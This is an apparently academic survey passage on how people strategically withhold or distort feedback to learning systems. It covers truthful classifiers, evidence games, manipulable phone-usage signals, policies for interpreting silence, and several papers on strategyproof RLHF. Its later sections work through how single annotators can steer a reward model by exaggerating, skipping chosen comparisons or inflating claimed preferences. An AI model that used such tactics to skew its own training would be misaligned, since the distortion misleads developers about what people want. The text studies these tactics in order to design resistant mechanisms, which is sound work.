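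Researchers have mostly developed truthful rules for decisions such as college admissions and loans, where every applicant wants the same answer.

### Applicants who leave out a bad score

*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) considers American colleges that ask for a score from at least one admission test, the SAT or the ACT. Some applicants take both and report only the better result. The college can't distinguish them from applicants who took only one test because their school required it.

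If everyone had taken both tests, the college could reject any application with a missing score, and everyone would report both. This stops working when some people are missing a score for an innocent reason, because the college would also reject the good applicants among them.

In the paper's example, each score is either high or low. Ideally, the college would accept applicants who took only the second test and scored high, but reject those with a low first score and a high second score. It can't do both, because an applicant with a low first score can withhold it and look like someone who never took the first test.

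The best compromise depends on how many applicants of each type there are. In an invented example, 10 applicants took only the second test and scored high, 7 of whom deserve a place. Another 15 scored low on the first test and high on the second, 3 of whom deserve a place.

| Whom the college means to accept | Mistakes if people report every score | Mistakes if people can withhold |
|---|---|---|
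| Only those who took just the second test | 6 | 15 |
| Both groups | 15 | 15 |
| Neither group | 10 | 10 |

The first rule looks best on honest data, but once applicants respond to it, it has the same result as accepting both groups. Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that when people can only leave things out, any rule the college announces gives everyone the same outcome as some truthful rule, so the college loses nothing by considering only truthful rules. Here the best truthful rule is to accept neither group.

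That is hard on the seven good applicants who took only the second test. Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may hurt people with more missing data, much as immigrants without a credit history may be unable to get a credit card. They consider this partly inevitable, because if applicants could get in without providing information, everyone could get in by withholding it.

### Three truthful classifiers

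A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, here "accept" and "reject". Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a classifier truthful if no applicant can turn a rejection into an acceptance by leaving information out of the application. They offer three ways to build a truthful classifier.

The minimum-cut method lists every possible application and assigns one penalty for accepting it and another for rejecting it, based on how many mistakes each decision would cause. Any combination of decisions that would reward withholding gets an infinite penalty. A standard algorithm for dividing networks then splits the list into acceptances and rejections with the lowest total penalty. If the college knows exactly how common each kind of applicant is, no other rule makes fewer mistakes. But the method can't generalise to combinations of scores it hasn't seen. If both scores can take any value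 between 0 and 1, practically every new applicant with two scores has a new combination, and the method rejects them all.

Hill climbing trains several simple classifiers, each using a different set of scores and rejecting anyone who lacks one of them. An applicant gets in if any classifier accepts them, so reporting another score can only give them more chances. The algorithm refits each classifier in turn on the applicants that all the others reject, and stops when the total number of mistakes no longer falls. Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that every truthful classifier is equivalent to some collection of this kind.

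The third method adapts logistic regression, which multiplies each piece of data by a weight, adds up the results and accepts anyone whose total is high enough. The truthful version counts missing data as zero and doesn't allow negative values or negative weights, so reporting something can raise the total but never lower it. A count of missed payments would be useless under these rules because it should lower the total, so designers have to reverse the scale and give points for having few of them. Someone who has missed many payments then gets the same total whether or not they report it.

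The researchers tested these methods on credit decisions from four countries, using equal numbers of good and bad applicants so that guessing would be right half the time. They deleted 20% of the data at random to represent innocent gaps, then simulated applicants who hid whatever hurt their chances. This table shows accuracy when the classifiers could use all the available data, with numbers sorted into categories:

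| | Ordinary logistic regression, honest applicants | Ordinary logistic regression, applicants who withhold | Truthful logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

The truthful version was at most three percentage points less accurate than the ordinary version when applicants were honest, and up to 27 points more accurate when they weren't. The ordinary version did badly because it replaced each missing value with the average or most common one, so applicants whose real value was worse could gain by withholding it. Withholding did little harm when the filled-in values happened to look unfavourable. For example, in a test on the Australian data with only four details per applicant, it reduced the ordinary version's accuracy from 79.6% to 79.1%.

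Hill climbing was the most consistent method with four pieces of information, while minimum cut was right only 50–55% of the time with all the data.

These simulated applicants knew the classifier and responded to it perfectly, so the simulation exaggerates how much real people would exploit an ordinary classifier. The classifiers also learned from data that nobody had strategically withheld. Recommender logs seldom meet that condition, because users were already responding to an earlier algorithm. Krishnaswamy and colleagues leave open how to train a truthful classifier on such data.

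### When there is no favourable answer

All three methods rely on everyone wanting to be accepted. Suppose a meal-planning app decides how spicy to make someone's meals, and people can share verified restaurant receipts. A positive weight on curries makes the meals spicier. This suits someone who loves curry, but someone who bought the curries for their partner would hide the receipts. With a negative weight, the curry lover would hide them instead.

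Some people would hide the receipts even though the app's goal is exactly the same as theirs, because the receipts, though genuine, make its guess about them less accurate.

The idea behind hill climbing works better for preferences if the person, rather than the program, picks the most favourable result. The app could offer a menu of meal plans and add a plan for each fact that someone proves, without removing any. Proof of a nut allergy would add a nut-free plan, and curry receipts would add a spicy one. Revealing a fact can't hurt anyone, whatever their tastes, because they can still choose any plan that was already there.

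One drawback is that people have to do more of the choosing, which the app was supposed to do for them. The app also can't use what it learns to remove an unsuitable plan. And a menu doesn't help a shop that wants to charge enthusiasts more, because everyone would choose the lowest price.

### Whether a promise helps

Truthful rules often require the learner to act against what it has learned. In the admissions example, a college that accepts both groups has to admit people even though it can see that their first score is low. It may therefore need to make a binding promise about how it will respond, called a commitment, before anyone reveals anything.

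In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2016) ask how much such a promise improves decisions. In their example, a dean wants to pay a professor what the professor is worth. Half of professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence, such as an accepted paper, and are worth 90. The other quarter have bad evidence, such as a rejection letter, and are worth 30. Professors can hide evidence but not invent it.

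Without a promise, professors with good evidence show it and earn 90. Those with bad evidence withhold it, so the dean can't tell them from those with none and pays both groups their average value, 50. Dye's model predicts this pattern.

Suppose the dean could announce a salary for each kind of evidence in advance. Professors would show a rejection letter only if it earned them at least as much as showing nothing. But professors with bad evidence are worth less than those with none, so paying them more would make both salaries less accurate. The dean's best policy is still to pay both groups 50. Promising 50 for a rejection letter would make it safe to show one, but wouldn't make anyone's salary more accurate.

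Hart and colleagues prove that the best committed rule and the equilibrium always give the same outcome under these conditions:

- People can reveal all their evidence or part of it, but can't fabricate any.
- Everyone wants the highest reward they can get.
- For any type of person or mixture of types, the receiver has one ideal reward and does worse the further it moves from it.
- People reveal everything when hiding wouldn't earn them more, and there is always a tiny chance that they reveal everything anyway.

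The general argument is the same as for the dean. In such an equilibrium, people only pretend to be a more valuable type. To separate the two types, the receiver would have to give the less valuable one a higher reward, when the reason for separating them is to give it a lower one.

The last condition, called truth-leaning, rules out equilibria in which nobody reveals anything because the receiver would ignore it. According to *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (2020), a truth-leaning equilibrium may not exist if the receiver has only a limited number of possible responses, which could matter for a robot that can only stop or continue. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) gives another reason to expect the best committed outcome in these games. It shows that this outcome also passes a test based on what groups of types could gain by changing strategy together.

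The theorem may not describe how people behave. In a 2025 article also called *Evidence Games*, Osun and Ozbay tested a simple version in the laboratory and found that commitment did change the outcome, making the receiver's judgements more accurate and increasing the senders' rewards. They explain this by lying aversion. Some people will share bad news about themselves even if it earns them less, and a receiver who can set rewards in advance can take advantage of this. Leaving a film unrated probably feels less like lying than hiding a rejection letter does, so the effect on feedback may be smaller.

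### A promise to people with different wishes

Reward learners usually violate the second condition, because people don't all want the same thing. Hart and colleagues show that commitment can then help. The numbers in their example also fit an app that sets how many minutes people should exercise each day.

Suppose half of the app's users are healthy and half have a knee injury, and the right amount is 60 minutes for healthy users and 30 for injured ones. Healthy users want to do as much as possible. Injured users want 50 minutes, and they can either prove their injury with a doctor's note or keep quiet about it. Unless the app has promised otherwise, it gives 30 minutes to anyone with a note. Injured users therefore keep quiet, and the app gives everyone 45 minutes, which is 15 too few for healthy users and 15 too many for injured ones.

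If the app promises 35 minutes to people with a note and 65 to everyone else, injured users gain nothing by hiding the injury, because both times are 15 minutes from what they want. If they reveal it, the app is only 5 minutes wrong for each group. This pair has half the average squared error of 30 and 70 or 40 and 60, which Hart and colleagues list as the best pairs.

The app can now infer that everyone without a note is healthy and should do 60 minutes. It still has to give them 65, because at 60, injured users would go back to hiding their injuries. Like the planner who sets factory targets, the company may find this promise hard to keep.

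The promise also works only because the app knows what each group wants. If injured users wanted 60 minutes instead of 50, they would prefer 65 to 35 and hide their injuries. A rule tailored to one set of preferences may therefore fail when those preferences change, whereas a menu that only grows works whatever people want.

### Giving less weight to signals that people can fake

Most feedback is easier to fake than a doctor's note. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study signals that people can distort with some effort and conclude that a learner should commit to giving such signals less weight than the data seem to justify.

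Suppose a music service asks people how much they like jazz and sets the amount of jazz in their feed to w times their rating, plus a constant. The more weight w the service gives to ratings, the more people exaggerate:

rating = true taste + w · g

Here g is how readily a person exaggerates. If g were the same for everyone, the service could subtract the exaggeration and recover everyone's taste. But g varies, so the service can't tell someone who loves jazz from someone who likes it mildly and exaggerates.

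In the paper's numerical example, g varies as much as taste does and is unrelated to it. If the service chooses the constant well, its average squared error is (1 − w)² + w⁴. The first term is the error from responding too little to people's tastes, and the second is the error from responding to their exaggeration.

| What the service does | Weight on ratings | Weight the resulting data would justify | Average squared error |
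|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores ratings | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Takes ratings at face value | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Adjusts the weight until it matches the data | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

At a weight of 0.68, the service is making the best use of the ratings it receives, so lowering the weight slightly does little harm. Even a slight cut reduces exaggeration, which makes the ratings more informative. The total error is lowest at 0.59. The more honest ratings the service receives there would justify a weight of 0.74, but if it raised the weight, people would exaggerate more, and repeated adjustments would bring it back to 0.68.

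People can fake the signal here, so commitment helps, unlike in evidence games. In this example, allowing for exaggeration cuts the error by about two thirds, and committing cuts the remaining error by only about 9%.

The result also depends on exaggeration taking some effort. If it were ten times as easy, the best weight would fall to about 0.16 and the error would rise to 0.77, not much better than ignoring ratings. A thumbs-up takes almost no effort, so when people have a strong reason to mislead a system, even the best weight may not make its inferences accurate.

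Frankel and Kartik's model allows for people who want different things. Someone who wants less jazz than the service would give them can have a negative g and understate their taste. But each person must always want more or always want less, so the model doesn't cover the moderates who wanted exactly 10% cat videos and would exaggerate only until they got 10%.

A second difficulty is that the service in this model is meant to learn only people's tastes. Frankel and Kartik note that the result can reverse if the designer also cares enough about g. The designer of a reward learner may well care about g, because a reward function also describes how strongly people want things, and the people who try hardest to influence the system may be the ones who care most.

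### A test with phones in Kenya

A learner can also give more weight to signals that are harder to fake. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested this with 1,557 people in Kenya. Lenders' apps there use phone records to decide who gets a loan, and borrowers have learned to behave in ways that raise their credit limits.

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them through weekly challenges. To find out how easily people could change each habit, they first offered money for changing one habit at a time, such as 3 shillings for every text sent. Each extra cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while each extra cent per person called during working hours led them to call only about 0.5 more people.

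In general, outgoing messages and calls were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. Simple measures such as the average length of a call were easier to manipulate than complicated ones such as how much call lengths varied. People also differed in how easily they could manipulate their behaviour, as they do in Frankel and Kartik's model. Someone at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

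The researchers then used these measurements to build a rule they call strategy-robust. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that best fit people's existing behaviour. The strategy-robust method predicts how people will change their behaviour in response to each possible set of weights, then chooses the set that will be most accurate after those changes. It gives a habit less weight if people can easily change it, even if it is currently the best predictor.

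To test the rule, the researchers offered some participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had a high income, and gave others similar challenges for qualities such as intelligence. They also varied how much participants knew about the rule. Revealing the rule made ordinary methods perform 23% worse on average, and the strategy-robust method about 8% worse. A rule that still works after people have read it is valuable because the law may require a bank or a government to explain its decisions.

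These percentages come from weak predictions. Phone use explained only about 2% of the differences in people's incomes and intelligence scores. The experiment is good evidence that designers can measure manipulation and adjust for it, but the benefit could be much larger or smaller with a stronger predictor.

A more familiar response to manipulation is to retrain the system whenever people change their behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case in which this works badly. An ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.27 before people responded to it and 3,961 afterwards. Retraining once reduced the error to 626 and retraining twice to 8.4, but after a thousand rounds it was still slightly above the 1.94 that the strategy-robust rule achieved immediately. When each retraining used only the latest round of data, the weights swung back and forth without settling. The researchers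 chose this simulation to show how standard methods can fail, so typical cases are probably less extreme.

A recommender's developers could use the same approach by paying some users to change one kind of signal for a week. They would probably find that likes are easy to fake and hours of listening are harder, since the user has to spend that time listening or at least leave the music playing. But Björkegren and colleagues also had survey data on people's actual incomes. The developers would have to create a similar record of actual preferences, perhaps by having users rank songs in advance.

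Their method also assumes that everyone prefers a larger payment. If some users want the system to infer that they love jazz and others want it to infer that they don't, designers need to know each user's aim before they can correct for the manipulation. Manipulation can even improve predictions when it is easiest for the people the system is meant to identify. If only real jazz fans could tolerate playing ten hours of jazz to influence the system, it should count those hours as evidence that a user likes jazz.

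### Five policies for silence

Silence takes no effort and needs no forgery, so neither the truthful classifiers nor the down-weighting of manipulable signals fully settles how a learner should interpret it. Designers have at least five options:

| Policy | What it assumes | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore silence | Silence has little to do with what people want | Distracted people don't mislead the learner | Any evidence that silence contains |
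| Assume the worst | Nearly everyone has something to reveal, can prove it and knows the policy | People reveal almost everything | Accuracy about people with an innocent reason for silence |
| Model the innocent causes | Designers know how common each cause is | The most accurate guesses, if the model is right | Some people still hide, and a wrong model misleads the learner |
| Promise not to use silence | People know about the promise and believe it | Privacy, and less reason to send false signals | Any evidence that silence contains, even when using it would help |
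| Ask a finer question | People hide because the existing signals are too crude | Information that both sides want to share | People's time, and nothing is gained from those who want to mislead |

The secret-number game gives an idea of how much the choice among the first three matters. Suppose everyone knows the learner's policy, but only some people can prove their type from 1 to 5, and the others have to stay silent. The learner guesses 3 after silence if it ignores it, 1 if it assumes the worst, and the true average of the silent people if it has a correct model of why they are silent. This table shows the average squared error:

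| Share of people who can prove their type | Ignore silence | Assume the worst | Model the causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.90 | 5.40 | 1.90 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 1.37 |
| 95% | 1.05 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

Assuming the worst about people who stay silent works better than ignoring their silence only if more than 80% of people can prove their type. When most people who stay silent have innocent reasons, as is probably the case with recommender systems, even a perfect model of those reasons is hardly better than ignoring the silence.

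Modelling the causes of silence does at least as well as the other two policies in this table when designers correctly estimate the share of people who have something to reveal. If they assume 95% when the true share is 10%, the learner's error is 4.06, more than twice the error from ignoring silence. If they assume 10% when the true share is 95%, the error is 0.98, slightly less than from ignoring silence. Designers who are unsure should therefore assume that more silence is innocent than they suspect, for much the same reason that they might prefer a literal reading when they don't know whether people are teaching.

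In this game, promising not to treat silence as evidence can't make the learner more accurate. Hart and colleagues make a similar argument about the right to remain silent in American courts, where judges and juries may not hold a defendant's refusal to answer against them. Their theorem implies that a court that wants accurate verdicts should be allowed to count silence against a defendant. They contrast the American rule with a 1994 English law, under which failing to mention something during questioning may harm a defendant's case if they later rely on it in court.

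Accuracy about silent people is one reason to make such a promise. Another is that it protects people who value privacy for its own sake, as some did in Benndorf's experiments, and gives them less reason to lie. If a missing rating counts as a dislike, a listener who wants to keep their taste private may press "like" at random, which will give the learner worse information than silence would.

The promise has to be specifically about silence, and users have to be told about it. A learner that ignores silence without telling users gets none of these benefits, because those who suspect it of making inferences from their silence will behave as if it does. A company could also promise to limit how much silence affects its estimates, much as Frankel and Kartik's service limits the weight of ratings.

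Of the five policies, only asking a finer question can help when people's wishes differ in ways the learner doesn't know. The moderate who avoided the cat-video button would gladly have asked for a few cat videos if that had been an option. But each new question takes time, and people can ignore it too, so a learner that asks about everything will soon have more unanswered questions to interpret.

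A household robot could occasionally ask about movements that nobody corrects. After a randomly chosen one in ten of them, for example, it might ask whether the person saw what it did and whether it was all right. If people have no reason to mislead the robot, their answers will show how often silence means approval and how often it means that nobody was looking. The robot could then use those proportions to interpret the silences it didn't ask about.

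## Several people trying to steer one model

A household robot usually has to please more than one person. If a robot has only one user and gives them exactly what they ask for, they have no reason to lie. But if it averages what several people ask for, each of them can pull the average their way by exaggerating, even though the robot is doing its best for the group.

### The average and the median

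Three people share a chatbot, and each reports how long its answers should be, on a scale from 0 (one line) to 1 (an essay). Their ideal lengths are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and each wants the final length to be as close as possible to their own ideal.

If the chatbot uses the average, honest reports give 0.4, and the third person can move it to 0.5 by reporting 1. The other two can retaliate by reporting 0, which brings the average down to 0.33. Nobody can then do better by changing their report. The third person ends up further from 0.7 than if everyone had been honest, and the chatbot has received two 0s and a 1 from people whose real preferences are less extreme.

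The median, or middle report, is 0.3. The third person can't raise it, and reporting less than 0.3 would only lower it. The first person can't lower it, and the second already has what they want, so the median is strategyproof here. With an even number of people, the chatbot must pick one of the two middle reports. If it averaged them, the two people in the middle could gain by exaggerating.

Staying silent would hurt the third person under both rules. Without their report, the average falls to 0.25, and the median falls to 0.2 or 0.25, depending on how the chatbot handles an even number of reports. Under either rule, withholding an honest report never moves the result closer to what that person wants. The danger with this kind of pooled feedback is therefore that people will exaggerate their preferences rather than withhold them.

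The median doesn't depend on how far away people's ideals are, so the third person's ideal could be 0.31 or 1 and the median would be the same. Whether that is a fault depends on the designers' aim. The median minimizes the total distance from people's ideals, while the average minimizes the total squared distance.

### Ordinary RLHF as an election

Annotators in RLHF usually compare answers instead of reporting a number. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the usual training method then ranks answers by their Borda count. In an election, a candidate's Borda count is the number of rivals ranked below them, added up over all voters. In RLHF, it amounts to the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the others.

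Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins matches its actual number, apart from a small correction that keeps scores from growing too large. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by wins. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real RLHF meets these conditions only roughly.

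It has long been known that voters can gain by misreporting under a Borda count. Suppose nine annotators compare answers A, B and C. Four prefer B, then A, then C. Three prefer A, then B, then C. The last two prefer C, then A, then B. This table gives the average share of comparisons each answer wins, provided that all three pairs count equally in training:

| What B's four supporters do | A | B | C |
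|---|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 67% | 61% | 22% |
| Skip the comparison of A with C | 58% | 61% | 31% |
| Say that C is better than A | 44% | 61% | 44% |
| Skip everything | 80% | 30% | 40% |

B loses if its four supporters are honest, but wins if at least two of them pretend that A is worse than C. B also wins if its supporters decline to compare A with C, which withholds four votes from its rival A, but this works only if all four do it. Supporters can therefore gain by skipping a particular comparison, even though staying completely silent would hurt them.

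Comparisons also don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from comparisons whether to mention the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. If 80% of users find the information slightly annoying and lose 1 point each, while the other 20% gain 20 points each, mentioning it is worth 3.2 points per user on average. But it loses 80% of its comparisons with other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. A student who badly needs the grant can't honestly express that in a comparison, though they could make the chatbot more likely to mention it by rating the closest competing content lower than they really would.

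As a remedy, they propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores, which widens where annotators disagree. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but only 53% when the two kinds of judgement were mixed. A low percentage could warn developers of a conflict, but an annotator who exaggerates will look much like one who honestly disagrees.

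### One liar among many annotators

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask whether any training method could remove the incentive to misreport. In their model, k annotators each judge n pairs of answers. Each answer has measurable features, such as detail and warmth, and each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of them. Annotators choose according to the Boltzmann formula, using their true weights if they are honest and different weights if they are strategic. The developers want the behaviour that gives annotators the highest average reward, while each annotator cares only about their own reward.

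One of the paper's examples has two annotators and two possible replies. Reply A scores 1/2 for detail and 1/2 for warmth, and reply B scores 3/4 for detail and 0 for warmth. The first annotator cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. If both are honest, A wins with a total of 1 to B's 0.75. But if the first claims to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. The first annotator then gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the second gets 0 instead of 0.5.

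The damage can be much worse. In another of their examples, adapted here with invented numbers, ten annotators each get 1 point from a helpful answer. An eleventh gets 0 points from that answer and 0.01 points from a useless one that mentions their football team. The useless answer also rhymes, which nobody cares about. If the eleventh annotator claims that rhyme is worth 11 points, the useless answer wins by 11 to 10, and the group's total falls from 10 points to 0.01.

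Annotators can influence these numbers through their choices, without entering them directly. With β fixed, someone who picks the rhyming answer almost every time appears to care intensely about rhyme.

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that a single strategic annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. This is true if the loss is measured as a share of the group's possible benefit. But the example works only because the other annotators' preferences are so weak that one person is allowed to claim a preference as strong as all of theirs combined. The paper's figure for the loss is also based on the sum of the annotators' rewards, although the paper defines welfare as their average. If there is a fixed limit on how strong a preference anyone can express, the loss in average reward that one liar can cause shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of annotators.

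### Why a strategyproof method can fail badly

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of annotators. With ten annotators, the worst-case loss is at least 90%.

The proof shows that any election can be rewritten as an RLHF problem by treating each option as an answer with its own feature. A strategyproof RLHF method would therefore give a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if voters may rank the options in any order, such a rule must either always obey one particular voter or limit the outcome to two options. A strategyproof RLHF method must then have one of the same two defects.

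Each defect can be very costly:

- Suppose the method always obeys Ann. Her favourite answer is worth 1 to her and nothing to anyone else. Her second choice is worth 0.99 to her and 1 to each of the other nine annotators. The method picks her favourite, for a total of 1, when it could have had 9.99.
- If the method only ever chooses between two answers, everyone may want a third and get almost nothing from those two.

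A strategyproof method could pick an annotator at random and obey them, but this doesn't avoid the problem. Each annotator might have a different favourite that is useless to the rest, while all of them share a second choice that is nearly as good. Obeying any one of them would again give a total of about 1 out of 10.

The theorem describes the worst case, and these preferences are unusually awkward. It didn't apply to the median in the chatbot example because the ways the three people could rank lengths were restricted. For example, someone whose ideal length is 0.2 must prefer 0.3 to 0.7.

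### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the median to get around the theorem in a restricted class of problems. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights from that person's comparisons alone.
2. Draw a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators, and repeat this for every combination of weights within the margins.
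4. Score each possible way for the model to behave by the least favourable of these medians, and choose the behaviour with the best score.

The fourth step is the pessimistic part. It stops the algorithm from relying on weights that the data barely support.

The main assumption is that the model can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. If the estimates were exact, it would then raise each feature with a positive median weight as far as possible and lower each one with a negative median weight just as far as it could. That is a majority vote on each feature, so nobody could gain by lying. The annotator who pretended to dislike warmth gained only because the choice between A and B tied warmth to detail. Real features are often tied together too, since an answer can't easily become both more thorough and shorter.

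Estimates are never exact, so the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

- gain from lying ≤ κ · √(d/n)
- shortfall from the best welfare ≤ √(d/k) + κ* · k · √(d/n)

Here d is the number of features. κ measures how poorly an annotator's comparisons cover everything the model might do, and κ* measures how poorly they cover the best behaviour. The first bound depends on the broader coverage because a lie could push the model towards almost any behaviour.

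Asking each annotator four times as many questions halves the possible gain from lying. The second term of the shortfall grows with the number of annotators, so if their number doubles, each must answer four times as many questions to keep that term the same. The omitted constants grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, because people with very strong preferences answer almost every question the same way, so their answers reveal little about how strong those preferences are.

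The first term of the shortfall is wrong in general. It relies on a lemma that the median of many annotators' weights approaches their average, which is true when tastes are symmetric but not when they are lopsided. If 70% of annotators give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 30% give it a weight of 1, the median is −0.1 but the average is 0.23. The algorithm will turn the feature down when the group as a whole would benefit from turning it up, and recruiting more annotators won't help. The method is robust to exaggeration because it disregards how strongly people feel, so in cases like this it also disregards a minority's strong but sincere preferences.

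### Choosing which questions to answer

The 2025 model covers misreporting but not silence, because it fixes in advance which comparisons each annotator will answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that annotators can't influence κ, since it depends on the questions and not on the answers. If annotators could skip questions, they could influence κ, and the guaranteed limit on what they could gain by lying would loosen.

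Skipping every question would still be a poor strategy in the ideal version of the algorithm, since withdrawing from a majority vote can't help one's own side. It is more worrying when annotators answer just enough questions to look cooperative and skip those where honesty would help a rival, as B's supporters did. Developers can make this harder by assigning the questions themselves and requiring an answer to each.

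### Charging people for their influence

Economists also get around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by using money. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider groups, such as hospitals with different specialities, that share the cost of adapting one language model. Each group reports its size and a reward function. The provider trains the model to maximise the groups' total reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

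Without payments, a group can nearly always gain by understating how much it values its least favourite outputs. Sun and colleagues therefore propose charging each group for the loss it imposes on the others. The charge is the others' total benefit from a model trained without that group, minus their total benefit from the model actually trained.

The chatbot with three users shows how this works. Suppose that each person's loss is $1,000 times the squared distance from their ideal, and that the chatbot uses the average, which makes the total loss as small as possible. The third person then has these options:

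| The third person | Result | Own loss | Charge | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports 0.7 honestly | 0.40 | $90 | $45 | $135 |
| Reports 1 | 0.50 | $40 | $125 | $165 |
| Stays out | 0.25 | $202.50 | $0 | $202.50 |

The third person can still move the result by exaggerating, but the added charge is more than the change is worth to them. The charge makes them bear the others' losses as well as their own, so they want what is best for the group. For the same reason, they can never do better by staying completely silent and using the model trained without them than by taking part honestly.

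Computing the charges requires an extra training run for each group. Sun and colleagues suggest stopping these runs early, or using versions of the model saved during the main run. Stopping early preserves the incentive to be honest but may produce negative charges, while using saved versions gives up the strict guarantee.

They tested the scheme with Llama-2 7B, a small language model, and two simulated groups that wanted different things, such as harmless answers and funny ones. Without charges, a group benefited from overstating its size or shifting its reported reward function away from the other group's. With charges, honest reporting was best in every case tested. To limit training, they chose among a limited set of blended models, and they tried only those two kinds of lie.

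The scheme suits customers buying a service. But annotators expect to be paid for their work, and few would accept a job that charged them for each opinion that changed the result.

### Giving accurate annotators more weight

Instead of charging people, developers could reward honesty with influence. In Hao and Duan (2024), *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, each annotator states the probability that one answer is better than another. The developers then observe which answer customers actually prefer, and update the annotator's weight:

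new weight = old weight × (1 − α · average squared error)

Here α sets how severe the penalty is. An annotator who believes there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer the first answer expects a squared error of 0.21 if they report 0.7, but 0.30 if they report 1. An annotator who wants to keep as much weight as possible should therefore report their true belief.

Hao and Duan measure how much worse the combined forecast does than the most accurate annotator. Over T rounds, this gap grows in proportion to √T under their rule, but to T if the developers use a plain average or a median. With the median, annotators in their model can also gain by misreporting. They want to be the one whose report counts, so they try to guess where the middle will be and may all settle on the same arbitrary number.

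The rule needs a right answer to compare reports with, so it suits forecasting better than conflicts of taste. An annotator from a minority group who honestly reports what that group likes will lose influence whenever most customers disagree. The paper also assumes that people want influence for its own sake. Someone who wants to steer the model could gain influence through months of accurate answers, then use it on the one topic they care about. Hao and Duan's simulations used randomly generated preferences, so they don't test how real annotators would respond.

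The rule could also reward annotators for skipping questions, if they were allowed to. Weights never rise, and each error lowers them. If a skipped question counted as no error, the annotator who was 70% sure would do better to skip it and let everyone else's weight shrink. To prevent this, developers would have to penalize skipped questions, such as with the 0.25 penalty for answering 0.5.

### Demonstrations with consequences

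In an assistance game, a robot shares its user's goals but has to learn what they are. When there are several users, the robot tries to maximise their total reward, but each user still wants to maximise their own. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches a demonstration from each user, pools the demonstrations and imitates their average.

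A person can quickly compute the best misleading demonstration by multiplying the number of people by the result they want, then subtracting what the others demonstrate. In the chatbot example, the third person wants 0.7 and the others report 0.2 and 0.3, so the third person would need to report 3 × 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 1.6. The scale stops at 1, so 1 is the nearest they can get. The calculation is easy here, though researchers sometimes hope that manipulation will be too hard to calculate.

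Lying doesn't always help, however. In an earlier paper, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) simulated two people teaching a robot to move around a grid. The second person did best by demonstrating honestly when the two valued some of the same features, but did better by exaggerating when they shared none.

Their solution is to learn from things people do for their own benefit. If someone using a shared robot for a real job gives it a misleading demonstration, the job gets done badly. Suppose the length of the third person's own answer this week matters as much to them as the chatbot's later behaviour, with losses again equal to squared distances. Their best choice is then about 0.79 instead of 1, and the average is 0.43. If their own answer mattered ten times as much as the later behaviour, they would choose 0.71.

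Fickinger and colleagues prove that exaggeration stops entirely if the choices are distinct and their immediate consequences matter enough. Even moderate consequences help. When three people vote on three options, the share of possible preferences that gives someone a reason to lie falls from a third to a ninth if casting the vote matters as much as the outcome. In ordinary annotation, by contrast, the annotator loses nothing by picking the worse of two answers.

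### Who has a reason to steer

All of these models assume that people care what the system learns. Paid annotators may care more about keeping their job. Coyne notes that developers sometimes check annotators' answers against "gold-standard" labels the developers wrote, or against other annotators' answers. Annotators who fear failing such a check have a reason to guess what the developers or other annotators would say. This distorts the data too, but it pulls everyone towards the expected answer. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many annotators may also have no firm opinion to promote.

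The checks make sense if the annotators' job is to apply the developers' standards to new cases. Coyne contrasts this with using annotators as representatives of the public, whose choices have their own authority. Agreement is the wrong test for representatives, because they are supposed to disagree. They are also more likely to care about the outcome, so the developers would lose a safeguard when annotators had the most reason to steer the model.

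One person's signals have little effect in a large pool, as with the video feed that everybody shared, but an annotator who judges most of the examples on a narrow subject could greatly influence the model on that subject. People may also steer a model without expecting to benefit, like the participants who gave up money to teach fairness to an AI that only others would face.

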